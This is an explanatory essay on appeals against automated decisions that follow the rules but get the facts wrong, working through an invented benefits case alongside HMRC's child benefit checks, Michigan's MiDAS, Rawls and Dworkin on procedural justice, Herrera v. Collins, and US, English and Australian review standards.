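# When a Decision Follows the Rules but Gets the Facts Wrong: Appeals Against Automated Decisions

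## What does it mean for a decision to follow the rules and still be wrong?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people and organisations, such as whether a benefit continues, whether a post stays online, or which party to a contract owes the other money. Most institutions that use it allow some form of appeal, meaning any request for somebody inside or outside the institution to look at the decision again. Some appeals succeed because the institution broke its own rules. Other appeals come from people who can't point to a broken rule, because the institution took every step it had authorised for reaching the decision (its sanctioned process) and the decision is still wrong.

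In an invented case, Joan Pike is out of work and receives a monthly benefit that stops when a claimant earns more than a set amount. Each month the agency's software compares its list of claimants with the wages that employers report to the tax office. It finds another Joan Pike with the same date of birth on the payroll of a hospital two hundred miles away, and mistakenly links that woman's wages to the claimant's file. It sends the notice that the regulations require, waits the required fourteen days and stops the payments. An official with the proper authority approved this sequence in advance.

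The decision is procedurally correct because the authorised decision-maker reached it through the sanctioned process. It is also a substantive error because the outcome differs from what the benefit rule requires on the true facts. The error is one of fact, since the decision rests on a correct reading of the rule but a false belief about Pike.

### Process and outcome

A decision's process and outcome can each be right or wrong independently, which gives four combinations. Here, the process counts as right if the agency took its authorised steps, even if the steps themselves were poor.

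| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency follows its process** | The wages are Pike's own. She gets her notice, fourteen days pass and the payments stop. | The wages belong to the other Joan Pike. The claimant gets her notice, fourteen days pass and the payments stop. |
| **The agency breaks its process** | The wages are Pike's own, but the agency stops the payments without sending a notice. | The wages belong to the other Joan Pike, and the agency sends no notice either. |

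If the agency forgets the notice but the wages really are Pike's, it is unclear whether the mistake matters. US law requires courts reviewing agency decisions to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", a phrase *The Courts in Administrative Law* (2008) quotes from the statute. Roughly, the court asks whether the mistake harmed the person. There are reasons to object even to a harmless mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice points out that a procedure can treat people justly or unjustly whatever its result, for instance by giving or denying them a proper chance to put their case. It adds that social psychologists have often found that people care more about fair treatment than about how they fared in the end.

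Pike has the reverse problem. Anyone who compares her file with the regulations will find it in good order.

Something similar to Pike's case happened in Britain in 2025. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and generally only UK residents can claim it. To find claimants who had moved abroad, HMRC had their names compared with airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one. The auditors estimated that 38 per cent of the cases proved ineligible. Another 59 per cent either proved eligible or were removed from the exercise because wage records showed the claimant had a job in the UK.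 HMRC had by then begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of that 59 per cent may rest on the claimant's word. Still, Dunton (2026) reported in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that more than 8,000 genuine claimants lost payments without warning. Pike got notice first, whereas HMRC only started giving people a month to reply before suspension in March 2026. The auditors mostly criticised the process HMRC had settled on, and how little managers had scrutinised it, rather than staff who departed from it.

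### Where a substantive error gets in

False data are the most obvious source of such errors. If a payroll clerk at the hospital mistypes an identity number, the agency receives a false record before its software processes anything. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that lenders have the same problem when applicants give incorrect information or the bank stores it inaccurately.

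Pike's case is slightly different because both records are accurate. The mistake is inferring that they describe the same woman. The US government's No Fly List, which is meant to keep terrorists off aircraft, went wrong in the same way on a large scale. Calo and Citron (2020) report in *The Automated Administrative State* that its crude matching could not tell similar names apart and caught thousands of people, including military veterans and toddlers.

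A decision can also be wrong because it relies on a proxy, something measurable that an institution uses in place of what it wants to know. HMRC wanted to know where families lived, but it had data about flights. The data recorded an intention to travel, so a family that cancelled its trip could look as if it had left. When people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland, the data captured only their outward journey, as Dunton explains. Pike's case would have the same fault if the wages were hers but were back pay for work she did last year, and the rule counted only current earnings. The payroll entry would be accurate and correctly matched to her, but it would still be a misleading measure of her current earnings.

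Even a sound generalisation can be wrong about an individual. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, give the example of an insurer that charges more for bright red sports cars because their owners have more accidents. Even if the insurer is right about the owners as a group, it may be wrong about a skilled driver who applies.

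An institution accepts some errors in advance. Matching software typically gives each pair of records a score, and the agency has to choose the score above which it will treat two records as one person. Say the agency's tests show that 98 in every 100 matches above its cut-off are right, and it acts on 50,000 matches a year. It will then stop payments to about 1,000 people because of someone else's wages. When it chose the cut-off, it could have predicted how many people this would affect, but not which ones. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of how much of this risk to take as an ethical decision, which seems right, because a higher cut-off would spare some of the 1,000 people but miss more real overpayments. A decision can therefore meet the institution's own threshold and still be wrong about the person. HMRC's figures suggest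 how much risk an agency may tolerate when it opens an enquiry. The National Audit Office reports that only about half of enquiries in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks find an ineligible claim.

The last source of error is a misread rule. Before software can apply a regulation, a programmer has to translate it into code, and can get the translation wrong. Calo and Citron describe a benefits system in Colorado that cut off health cover for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It also refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in breach of Colorado law. These are substantive errors but not errors of fact, since the system could have cut off the patients even if its data about them had been complete and correct.

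Errors from any of these sources last longer when the person has no way to supply the missing fact. An Arkansas system for allotting home care had a field for foot problems. An assessor visited a man whose foot had been amputated and recorded that he had no foot problems. Barocas and colleagues use the episode to show how automation limits people to evidence that the software already has a field for. Pike's notice might come with a reply form whose only box is for the date her job ended, when she has no such date to give.

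A check of procedure would find none of these errors if it covered only whether the agency sent the notice, waited fourteen days and had the authority to act. A misread rule is more likely to be found than the others, because a lawyer can spot it by comparing the code with the regulations, without knowing anything about Pike. False data and bad matches will be found only if the approved process includes a step for testing them.

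HMRC's wage check shows that a review of procedure can catch a missing step only if the procedure requires it. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked in payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job before they opened an enquiry. According to the National Audit Office, this removed 12 per cent of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, by which time the family's payments had already stopped. An official who opened an enquiry without the check in 2024 would have broken the process. By September 2025 the process allowed this, so a review of procedure alone would not have caught the omission.

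### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), the philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known account of how fair procedures relate to right results.

Rawls began with the example of several people dividing a cake, who all agree that equal slices are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If he can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get, he will make the slices equal, because someone else would take any larger slice. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because the right result is defined independently of the procedure and the procedure is certain to produce it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

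In a criminal trial, the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, and the rules of evidence are designed to establish whether he did. But a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice, where there is an independent standard for the correct outcome but "there is no feasible procedure which is sure to lead to" it.

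Gambling has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, any resulting distribution of money is fair, and the only way to find out what it should be is to play. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. He added that the players must actually have made the bets, because a distribution is not fair just because fair gambling could have produced it.

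A decision's place among the three depends on whether anyone could know the right answer without knowing how the institution reached it. In Pike's case someone could, because whether she earned the hospital's wages was settled before the software ran. The same is true of where a family lives, whether an account holder posted a particular video, and whether a supplier delivered on time. It is also true of arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling. That agreement makes arbitration resemble the bet, but whether the goods arrived in June still doesn't depend on the ruling. The parties have agreed to limit complaints about a wrong answer, and they would not need that limit if the answer could not be wrong. So most adjudication is imperfect procedural justice, in which following the process is good evidence that the outcome is right but does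 not make it right.

Rawls's account of how trials fail fits automated systems less well. He attributed miscarriages of justice to "a fortuitous combination of circumstances" and not to human fault. But a matching rule that relies on name and date of birth will fail the next woman in Pike's position for the same reason. This is systemic error, in which one fault in the data, rule or model makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Rawls also assumed that a reasonable procedure gives the right result at least most of the time. Michigan's MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment claims, did not. Of the 40,195 claims that its algorithm tagged as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, about 85 per cent were not, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Clearing every one of those claims would have been right far more often, so it is hard to call the system an imperfect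 search for the truth.

The essay distinguishes the complaint that a machine got someone's facts wrong from the complaint that the machine is badly made. It argues that the second is the better basis for a right, which compulsory audits would enforce. Pike needs both an appeal and an audit, because an appeal might restore her money without changing the matching rule, and an audit that fixes the rule next spring would come too late to help with this month's rent.

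### The vocabulary of appeals

What Pike can get from an appeal depends on what the reviewer may look at and what the reviewer may do.

In merits review, someone other than the original decision-maker considers the facts and the rule afresh and may replace the outcome. Australia's Administrative Review Council, in *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), described this as stepping into the first decision-maker's shoes to find the "correct and preferable" decision. "Correct" means according to law, and "preferable" means the best of the lawful options on the facts. For Pike, there is only one lawful option once the reviewer knows whose wages they are. The Council thought that automatic decisions generally leave nothing for merits review to consider, but it made an exception where people can disagree about whether the triggering facts occurred, and there it would limit the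 review to those facts. Pike needs only that limited review, so the exception answers an agency that might object that it had no choice to review because the regulations oblige it to stop payments whenever earnings pass the limit.

Review of process only is narrower. In England and Wales its main form is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary explains that the court looks at how the body reached its decision, does not substitute the answer it thinks correct, and may leave the body free to make the same decision again lawfully. If a judge applied this approach strictly, Pike would lose because her notice was in order. If the agency had forgotten the notice, she would probably win, but the agency could then send one, wait fourteen days and stop her payments again over the same hospital wages.

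How much a reviewer can notice depends partly on the record, which is the data, documents and reasons that the institution based its decision on and that the reviewer can see. US courts must look at "the whole record", a statutory phrase quoted in *The Courts in Administrative Law*, but the whole record may still lack important facts. Pike's record contains a payroll figure, a confirmed match and a copy of the notice, but it does not mention a second Joan Pike.

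The standard of review defines how wrong a decision must be, and in what way, before a reviewer may interfere with it. Under a common standard, a court may set aside a US agency's findings of fact if they lack "substantial evidence", wording that a text in Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Administrative Action* describes as already conventional in a 1940 bill. A payroll entry with the right name and birthday might well count as substantial evidence, so a judge could suspect that the agency has the wrong woman and still have no grounds to interfere. A reviewer can override a decision, meaning replace or cancel it even though the institution followed its process, only if the record can show the error and the standard permits acting on it.

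Finality is the principle that a decision can no longer be challenged after some point, even if it may be wrong. Institutions have reasons for it, including cost and other people's reliance on the decision. In the US Social Security system, a decision of the agency's Appeals Council binds the parties unless someone goes to a federal district court, as the court explained in *Mullen v. Bowen* (on OpenJurist). If Pike's system has a similar rule and she misses the deadline, her payments may stay stopped even if she later gets a letter from the hospital confirming that it never employed her.

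## Why would an institution let a wrong decision stand?

Suppose the hospital's letter reaches the agency after Pike's deadline, and an official believes it but replies that the decision is final. The rule behind that reply has serious defenders, even though the reply sounds indefensible. Most of them had courts in mind rather than software, and their arguments work badly for Pike's dispute, though they work well for some others.

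### What finality is good for

Review takes money and time. An official who spends the afternoon on Pike's file can't spend it on somebody else's first claim. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2010) uses a simplified model to work out when an appeal is worth the expense. He concludes that appeals below some chance of success should not be heard. In a middle range, the court should first decide whether to take the case, and stronger appeals should go straight to a hearing. For example, if a hearing costs $200 and always finds the truth, and a mistaken stoppage costs the claimant $3,000, the hearing is worth holding when the chance of a mistake is above one in fifteen.

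Pike's letter puts her chances far above one in fifteen, so the argument from cost justifies turning away hopeless appeals, but not hers. The argument also leaves out how the possibility of appeal can improve decisions that nobody appeals. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argues that decision-makers do better work when a higher authority might reverse them. If they can foresee which decisions people would challenge, they will avoid making them, and there will be few challenges.

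Reviewers make mistakes too. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in the US Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* in 1953, observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some share of the decisions because judges see things differently. A reversal doesn't prove that the second decision is better. Jackson wrote that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final", and that a court above theirs would reverse many of their own reversals.

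Some evidence from automated systems supports a version of this worry. The Psyche essay cites research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 that suggests adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. Officials who worked with Michigan's MiDAS got about 44 per cent of their fraud findings wrong, which was far better than the algorithm alone but still close to half. These findings are mainly a reason to doubt reviews that rely on the same evidence as the software. A reviewer who has the hospital's letter has information that the software lacked.

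Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can reduce errors, if the right people appeal. Suppose the agency stops payments on 1,000 matches, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who is right 95 times in 100 and reviews all 1,000 will correct 19 mistakes and introduce 49 new ones. If she instead hears only the people who complain, and these are all 20 of the wrongly matched and 40 of the others, she will still correct 19 mistakes but introduce only two. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) says the reason for having appeals is that people know things about the errors in their own cases, and an appeal lets society use that knowledge cheaply.

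Open-ended review favours people with persistence and money, and it can increase the total number of errors if wronged people stay silent while others complain. Psyche's example is exam grades, which the International Baccalaureate estimated for 175,000 students in 2020, partly from statistical data. If families could appeal such grades one by one, wealthy parents might get deserved low marks raised while poorer students didn't challenge undeserved ones. Ranchordás (2022) makes a related point about government, where vulnerable people may be unable to exercise their rights because they can't deal with a digital bureaucracy.

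Cutting off appeals early doesn't obviously help other claimants. Those with lawyers are the most likely to meet a fourteen-day deadline. *The Enduring Challenges for Habeas Corpus* (2020), which looks back on half a century of American law on reopening convictions, argues that well-meant reforms have produced "endless hurdles, loops, and traps". The system uses enormous resources and often gives prisoners no real remedy. The article argues for rules that identify at the outset which cases deserve review. Applied to benefits, the same thinking would favour simple appeals and an agency that looks for similar mistakes without waiting for each victim to write in.

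Another reason for finality is that people act on decisions. A supplier that wins an arbitration may use the money to pay its own creditors, and undoing the award years later would shift the loss to a company that had planned around the award. Finality can also protect claimants. Without it, an agency could reopen a decision in Pike's favour and demand the money back long after she had spent it. But this argument applies only when somebody has relied on the outcome, and nobody made plans that depended on Pike's payments stopping. Pike herself had expected to pay her rent. Reliance also tends to build up over time, so it is a better argument for a deadline than for a very short one.

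Appeal judges often defer to whoever heard the evidence first, since a jury watched the witnesses and an appeal court has only a transcript. This is a strong argument when the case depended on whether a witness seemed truthful. It is much weaker when the case depended on a document that anyone can read, and it does not justify ignoring evidence found afterwards.

In arbitration, an institution can also argue that the parties agreed to the process. In *A Matter of Principle*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) compares this kind of fairness to a coin toss. If two people reasonably agree to toss, it is fair to hold the loser to the result. Two companies that choose an arbitrator may well have accepted some risk of error in return for speed. Pike did not accept such a risk, because only one agency pays the benefit she applied for.

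Dworkin's own argument doesn't require her to have agreed to the procedure. He thinks a government may hold people to an announced procedure if it treated everyone as equals when it adopted it. That means, among other things, that it didn't deliberately expose some people to a much greater risk of injustice than others. He accepts that no real society spreads the risk evenly. But a rule that matches people by name and birthday is much riskier for someone with a common name, and HMRC's use of flight data was riskier for families who flew out of Northern Ireland. An agency that knows about this kind of difference and keeps the rule can't easily defend it as a fair way to distribute the risk.

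### What a wrong outcome does to a person

In his essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure", Dworkin reached the coin toss through a puzzle about juries. Innocent people have a right not to be convicted. Juries of 25 might make trials slightly more accurate than juries of 12, but they would cost much more. If a country keeps juries of 12 to save money, some innocent people will go to prison as a result. The puzzle is whether the country therefore wrongs everyone it tries. Dworkin thought it didn't, but he also rejected the idea that procedures are purely a matter of costs and benefits.

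Dworkin imagines a "cost-efficient society" that would never knowingly convict an innocent person, but sets its trial rules by weighing the suffering of people convicted by mistake against the savings to everyone else. That calculation includes only what he calls bare harm, meaning the pain, frustration and lost liberty that punishment causes whether or not the person deserves it. Someone punished unjustly also suffers moral harm, which is the injury of the injustice itself and exists even if nobody ever finds out. If historians discovered that a man executed decades ago was innocent, most people would conclude that the world had gone worse than they thought, although the discovery wouldn't add to anyone's past suffering. A society that absolutely refuses to frame people must already believe in moral harm, so it is inconsistent if it ignores that harm when setting its trial rules.

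A sceptic can reply that an innocent prisoner suffers exactly what a guilty one suffers, and that calling the punishment unjust doesn't add to the suffering. Dworkin answers that his argument works just as well if injustice makes the situation worse without making the person worse off.

He extends it to civil cases, such as that of someone held liable for careless driving when he wasn't behind the wheel. Pike's case looks similar. Her bare harm is the unpaid rent and the worry, and her moral harm is that the state denied her something she was entitled to. If she had savings and the agency repaid her in full, most of the bare harm would disappear, but she would still have a complaint. The $3,000 in the earlier calculation covered only bare harm, so once moral harm is included, the chance of error that justifies a hearing should be lower than one in fifteen.

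The agency does not necessarily have to review decisions without limit. Dworkin thinks people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight and apply that weight consistently, but no right to the most accurate procedure possible. Consistency is a demanding requirement. He notes that civil law generally treats a mistake in either direction as equally bad, so an agency that reopens closed cases to recover overpayments, but not to restore payments it wrongly stopped, would have trouble meeting that requirement.

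Dworkin also thought it worse to inflict an injustice knowingly than by accident, partly because doing so knowingly involves a lie. His example was framing a defendant, but the same reasoning applies to the official who believes the hospital's letter. The agency was mistaken when it first stopped the payments, but if it now tells Pike that she earned too much, it is lying to her. It could avoid the lie by admitting that she is right and refusing to pay because the deadline has passed. But it could then no longer defend the outcome as correct, and would have to rely entirely on the reasons for having a deadline.

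The process also loses some of its authority. If following it is only evidence that a decision is right, as in Rawls's imperfect procedural justice, better evidence can outweigh that. Likewise, a driver who trusts a map should stop relying on it for a bridge she can see is gone.

Many people who lose think the decision was plainly wrong. An agency that promises to correct plain mistakes has to read every complaint to find them, so it loses much of the time it saves by treating decisions as final. People also need disputes settled, and even a wrong decision can settle one, just as a referee's bad call lets the match continue. These are good reasons to ask an appellant for evidence that an official can check quickly, such as a letter from a payroll office, but poor reasons for refusing to read it. Because disputes need to be settled, Pike should respect the decision until someone with authority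 changes it, but that need is no reason for that person to let a wrong decision stand.

Fair procedures make losing easier to accept. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 about their views of the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people's views of the authorities depended more on how fairly the authorities had treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted. Tyler measured what people accept, which can't show whether the software found the right person's wages, but an agency might still conclude that if it is polite and explains itself well, it needn't correct many outcomes. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) that students rated a procedure for setting work targets as fairer when they could give their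 views, even if they spoke only after the experimenter had fixed the target. People might likewise be pleased with an appeal that let them speak but never changed a decision.

### Herrera v. Collins

The dispute over finality is sharpest when the penalty is death. In 1982 a Texas court sentenced Leonel Herrera to death for murdering a police officer, and he later pleaded guilty to killing another officer the same night. In *Habeas Corpus*, Breuer (1994) lists evidence including an eyewitness, bloodstains matching that other officer's blood type and a letter in which Herrera essentially admitted both killings. About ten years after the murders, Herrera relied on sworn statements that his brother Raul, who had since died, was the killer. One came from Raul's son, who said he had watched the shootings when he was nine.

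Texas gave defendants 30 days after sentence to ask for a new trial on new evidence. That deadline had passed, so Herrera turned to the federal courts through habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a government is holding a prisoner lawfully. The Supreme Court considered whether a state may execute someone who had a fair trial but claims that new evidence proves his innocence.

In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), six of the nine justices ruled against Herrera. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal habeas courts exist to prevent unconstitutional imprisonment, "not to correct errors of fact". He relied on several of the usual arguments for finality, saying that a second trial would be expensive and, with evidence a decade old, might well be less reliable than the first. He added that Herrera could still ask for clemency, the power to pardon prisoners or reduce their sentences,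 which he called the system's "fail safe".

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the Constitution forbids executing an innocent person however fair the trial was. *Simple Justice/Simple Murder* (Blais, 1993) quotes his conclusion that executing someone who can show his innocence "comes perilously close to simple murder". Blackmun thought clemency was no substitute, because a pardon is an act of grace and a constitutional right shouldn't depend on an official's unreviewable discretion. He wanted a lower court to decide whether Herrera was probably innocent, but Texas executed Herrera in May 1993.

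Most of the justices in Herrera's case didn't go as far as the newspaper headline "Not Guilty? It Doesn't Matter," which the Death Penalty Information Center's *Leonel Herrera and the Agony of Doubt* quotes. Rehnquist assumed, for the sake of argument, that a "truly persuasive demonstration" of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional, but found that Herrera's evidence fell far short. Three of the justices who voted with him wrote or joined separate opinions that accepted the same principle or assumption. Only Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas flatly denied that the Constitution gives a convicted person any right to have a court consider new evidence of innocence.

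Although the majority in Herrera let finality outweigh a man's life, its arguments don't justify letting finality outweigh Pike's month of benefit, because they depended on things that are missing from her case. Pike received only a notice, while Herrera had a jury, a lawyer and a prosecution that had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Herrera relied on old recollections that blamed a dead man, but an official could check Pike's payroll record today. The justices were also deciding whether federal judges should interfere with a state's conviction, which isn't an issue when an agency reviews its own work.

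Blackmun's argument doesn't transfer completely either. It depends on the special horror of killing an innocent person, and no court can reverse an execution. The agency can repay Pike, so she has a weaker claim to an expensive hearing. But it is also safer to believe her, because the agency can stop the payments again if the hospital's letter turns out to be a forgery.

States disagreed about when a judgment should become final, even for capital crimes. Breuer reports that when the Court decided the case, 17 states required defendants to file a motion for a new trial based on new evidence within 60 days of judgment, while 15 allowed them to file more than three years afterward.

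### When software makes the first decision

The agency could run last year's 50,000 matches through its software again overnight, but it would get the same answers, including the wrong one about Pike. A second review is useful only if it uses other evidence or a different method. If the agency already holds addresses and identity numbers, a program could compare those too, and the objection that review takes up officials' time would be much weaker.

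Paying for a review is also easier to justify when one fault causes many errors. US courts decide what procedures the government owes someone by weighing the likely value of an extra safeguard against its cost, a test set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that this test works badly for software, because finding out how a system reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit accumulates across all the decisions it got wrong. If an expert would charge $50,000 to analyse the matching rule, a court is unlikely to order the analysis to save Pike $3,000. If the rule has wrongly stopped payments to 1,000 people, they have lost $3 million between them, but a court that considers each case separately could still refuse the analysis every time.

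Once Pike's appeal reveals the fault, the agency can also search its files for everyone whose payments it stopped based on a name and a birthday. It can't know which of them are victims until it checks, but on Dworkin's view of knowing injustice, its ability to check makes the remaining errors harder to excuse as accidents.

Deference to the first fact-finder makes little sense when that fact-finder is software that heard no testimony. It processed a name, a date of birth and a payroll entry, and a reviewer can read all three and then telephone the hospital. Reviewers may defer anyway. Citron writes that hearing officers tend to presume computer systems are infallible, and that benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that this kind of lost accountability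 results from design decisions and isn't inevitable. If so, an agency that bought a system without proper records shouldn't be able to use their absence as a reason to let the system's decisions stand.

Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human judgment and group decisions have well-documented errors and biases, so a program should be compared with real officials rather than an ideal one. The program may be more accurate on average, but average accuracy is weak evidence about Joan Pike's case when the agency has a letter about her in particular. Fear of reversal, which Shavell thought would make adjudicators more careful, has no effect on a program. It can influence only the people who choose the program and set its thresholds, and only if reversals have bad consequences for them.

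### Accuracy for one person or for everyone

An agency that cares about accuracy may still have to choose between correcting Pike's case and preventing the next one. Jerry Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of disability claims in the US Social Security system, helps explain why people disagree about that choice. Mashaw found three ideas of justice among the programme's critics. Under the first, bureaucratic rationality, a just agency carries out the legislature's policy accurately and at the lowest cost. Under the professional treatment model, officials should act more like doctors and use their judgment to help the person in front of them. Under the moral judgment model, the agency should work like a court and hold a fair hearing to decide what each claimant deserves. Mashaw found all three attractive but thought an agency that pursued one would tend to crowd out the others.

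Suppose Pike's agency can afford either more hearings or a better matching rule. Of the 1,000 people it wrongly matches each year, 300 would appeal, and the hearings would correct nearly all of their cases. The better rule would prevent 900 of the 1,000 errors but leave the other 100 people with no hearing. By the standard of bureaucratic rationality, the new rule is far better. From the standpoint of moral judgment, each of those 100 people has lost money she was entitled to, and preventing 900 other errors does not justify leaving hers uncorrected.

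An agency can also be misled about its accuracy across the system if it measures accuracy by totals. An agency that wrongly stops 1,000 people's payments and wrongly continues another 1,000 may spend about the right amount overall. Dworkin rejects this kind of offsetting in criminal trials. He thinks the rules must keep the risk of injustice to the accepted level in each case, rather than let errors in opposite directions cancel out over the long run.

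Automation makes bureaucratic rationality more attractive, because managers can measure a matching rule's error rate and adjust the rule. The law professor Bernard Bell points out that under US administrative law agencies are also supposed to judge people individually and let outsiders review their decisions, and he thinks AI strains both norms. In Pike's case the conflict is partly avoidable. The comparison between 900 and 300 assumes that the agency would learn nothing from the hearings, but it would learn from the hospital's letter that Pike is owed money and that two women can share a name and a birthday. If it refused to read such letters, it might take years to discover that it needed a better rule.

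## How do courts treat errors of fact differently from errors of process?

Suppose Pike gives up on the agency and takes her case to someone who can overrule it. She has two pieces of evidence. The first is an attendance sheet in the agency's own file, which shows that she spent every weekday of that month on a job-search course at her local benefits office, two hundred miles from the hospital. The second is the hospital's letter, which she got only after the agency had made its decision.

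If Pike complained that the agency never sent her a notice, a judge would decide whether the law required one without deferring to the agency. Judges are far more reluctant to do the same with a question of fact, such as whose wages the software found. Depending on the kind of review, a reviewer who is certain that the agency has the wrong woman may be able to restore the payments, may only be able to send the case back, or may have to let the decision stand.

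### Merits review

Merits review gives Pike the best chance. In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal took over most federal merits review in October 2024. It generally decides a case on the evidence before it, including evidence the agency never had. A tribunal member who believes the hospital's letter can cancel the decision and restore the payments. Pike doesn't have to show that the agency acted unreasonably, or even that it could have known its decision was wrong.

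Britain's social security tribunals also decide the facts afresh, but they must ignore changes that happened after the decision under appeal. The rule does not exclude the letter, because it is new evidence about a fact that predates the decision. If Pike had in fact worked at the hospital and left a week after the agency's decision, the tribunal could not consider her departure. She would have to ask the agency for a new decision.

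### Clear error and substantial evidence

In the United States, appeal judges use the "clear error" standard mainly when they review facts found by a trial judge. Under *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), they may overturn a finding if the whole of the evidence leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that it is mistaken. Suppose Pike could sue the agency, and a trial judge who had seen the attendance sheet still found that she worked weekend shifts at the hospital. Appeal judges could overturn that finding if they were firmly convinced it was wrong, but not if they merely thought it was probably wrong, because the Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) that a choice between two permissible views of the evidence is never clear error.

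Judges usually review an agency's findings of fact for substantial evidence. Under this standard, a judge cannot overturn a finding just because she is sure it is wrong. She has to ask whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion. The Supreme Court said in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a disability benefits case, that this threshold is "not high". A payroll entry for weekend shifts far from a person's home might well meet it, because some people do travel a long way for such work.

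The judge can't consider the payroll entry alone, though. Since *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951), judges have had to take account of contrary evidence, which here means the attendance sheet. If the agency ignored the sheet, Pike can also argue that its decision was arbitrary. The Italian law professor Angela Ferrari Zumbini writes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) that people can challenge algorithmic decisions on that ground just as they can human ones.

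The difference between clear error and substantial evidence may be smaller than it sounds. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court found no earlier case in which a court had conceded that the choice between them would change the result. Whether the judge can read the hospital's letter probably matters more to Pike. Under either standard the judge normally can't, because the letter isn't in the record. But in Social Security cases, a federal court can order the agency to consider new evidence if it is material and the claimant had a good reason for not producing it earlier. The agency, not the judge, then decides what that evidence proves.

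### Mistakes of fact in English law

Judicial review in England focuses less on the facts. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explained that a court typically asks whether the decision-maker followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and chose from the range of reasonable responses. He added that judges rarely hear witnesses in these cases, because they don't normally need to settle disputed facts.

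For a long time English judges corrected factual mistakes only in narrow categories. The judgment in *Regina v London Residuary Body, ex parte Inner London Education Authority* (1987) lists three: facts on which the decision-maker's power depended, facts that were the only evidence for the decision, and facts that the decision-maker had to take into account. Pike's case might have fitted the second category, since the agency's only evidence against her was the payroll match.

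The Court of Appeal went further in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). E, an Egyptian, said he faced persecution for his sympathies with the Muslim Brotherhood. R, an Afghan whose case the court heard at the same time, had converted from Islam to Christianity. According to Casemine's *E v. Secretary of State for Home Department*, both men relied on reports that came out after their tribunal hearings but before the tribunal's decisions. The tribunal refused to consider the reports, and the men could appeal further only on a point of law. The court held that a mistake of fact can be an error of law if it makes a decision unfair. It set four conditions, which apply to Pike as follows.

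1. The mistake must concern an existing fact, or whether evidence on some point was available. Whether Pike worked at the hospital that month is an existing fact. Whether she is likely to commit fraud next year is not, so the test would be little use against a bad risk score.
2. The true fact must be "established", in the sense of being uncontentious and objectively verifiable. Pike meets this condition if the agency telephones the hospital and accepts the answer. If the agency insists that her letter is a forgery, she may fail even though she is telling the truth.
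3. Neither the person appealing nor her advisers may be responsible for the mistake. The software made the match, so Pike is probably safe. She would be in trouble if she had copied the wrong identity number onto her claim form.
4. The mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning, though it need not have been decisive. Pike's agency relied on nothing else. If the match had been one of forty inputs to a score, she would have to find out how much weight it carried.

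The court confined the new ground, at least initially, to areas of law where both sides share an interest in reaching the correct result. Asylum was one such area, and benefits seem to be another. Later in 2004, in *Kerr v Department for Social Development*, Baroness Hale described a benefit claim as an investigation in which the claimant and the department cooperate. If Pike wins, the court will normally cancel the decision and leave the agency to decide again. Similarly, the court sent E and R's cases back to the tribunal without ruling on what the new reports proved.

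The second condition probably limits the test most, and it reflects what the court is equipped to do. Local Government Lawyer points out that the Administrative Court has no fact-finders and gets its evidence almost entirely from witness statements. Successful challenges seem to have been uncommon, at least in the early years. In *Matters of fact*, Marlow and Brasted (2010) called a Court of Appeal decision from the previous year a rare example of a successful challenge. A court can correct a factual mistake most easily when the agency no longer disputes it, which is slightly odd because that is also when the agency should least need a court to make it put the mistake right.

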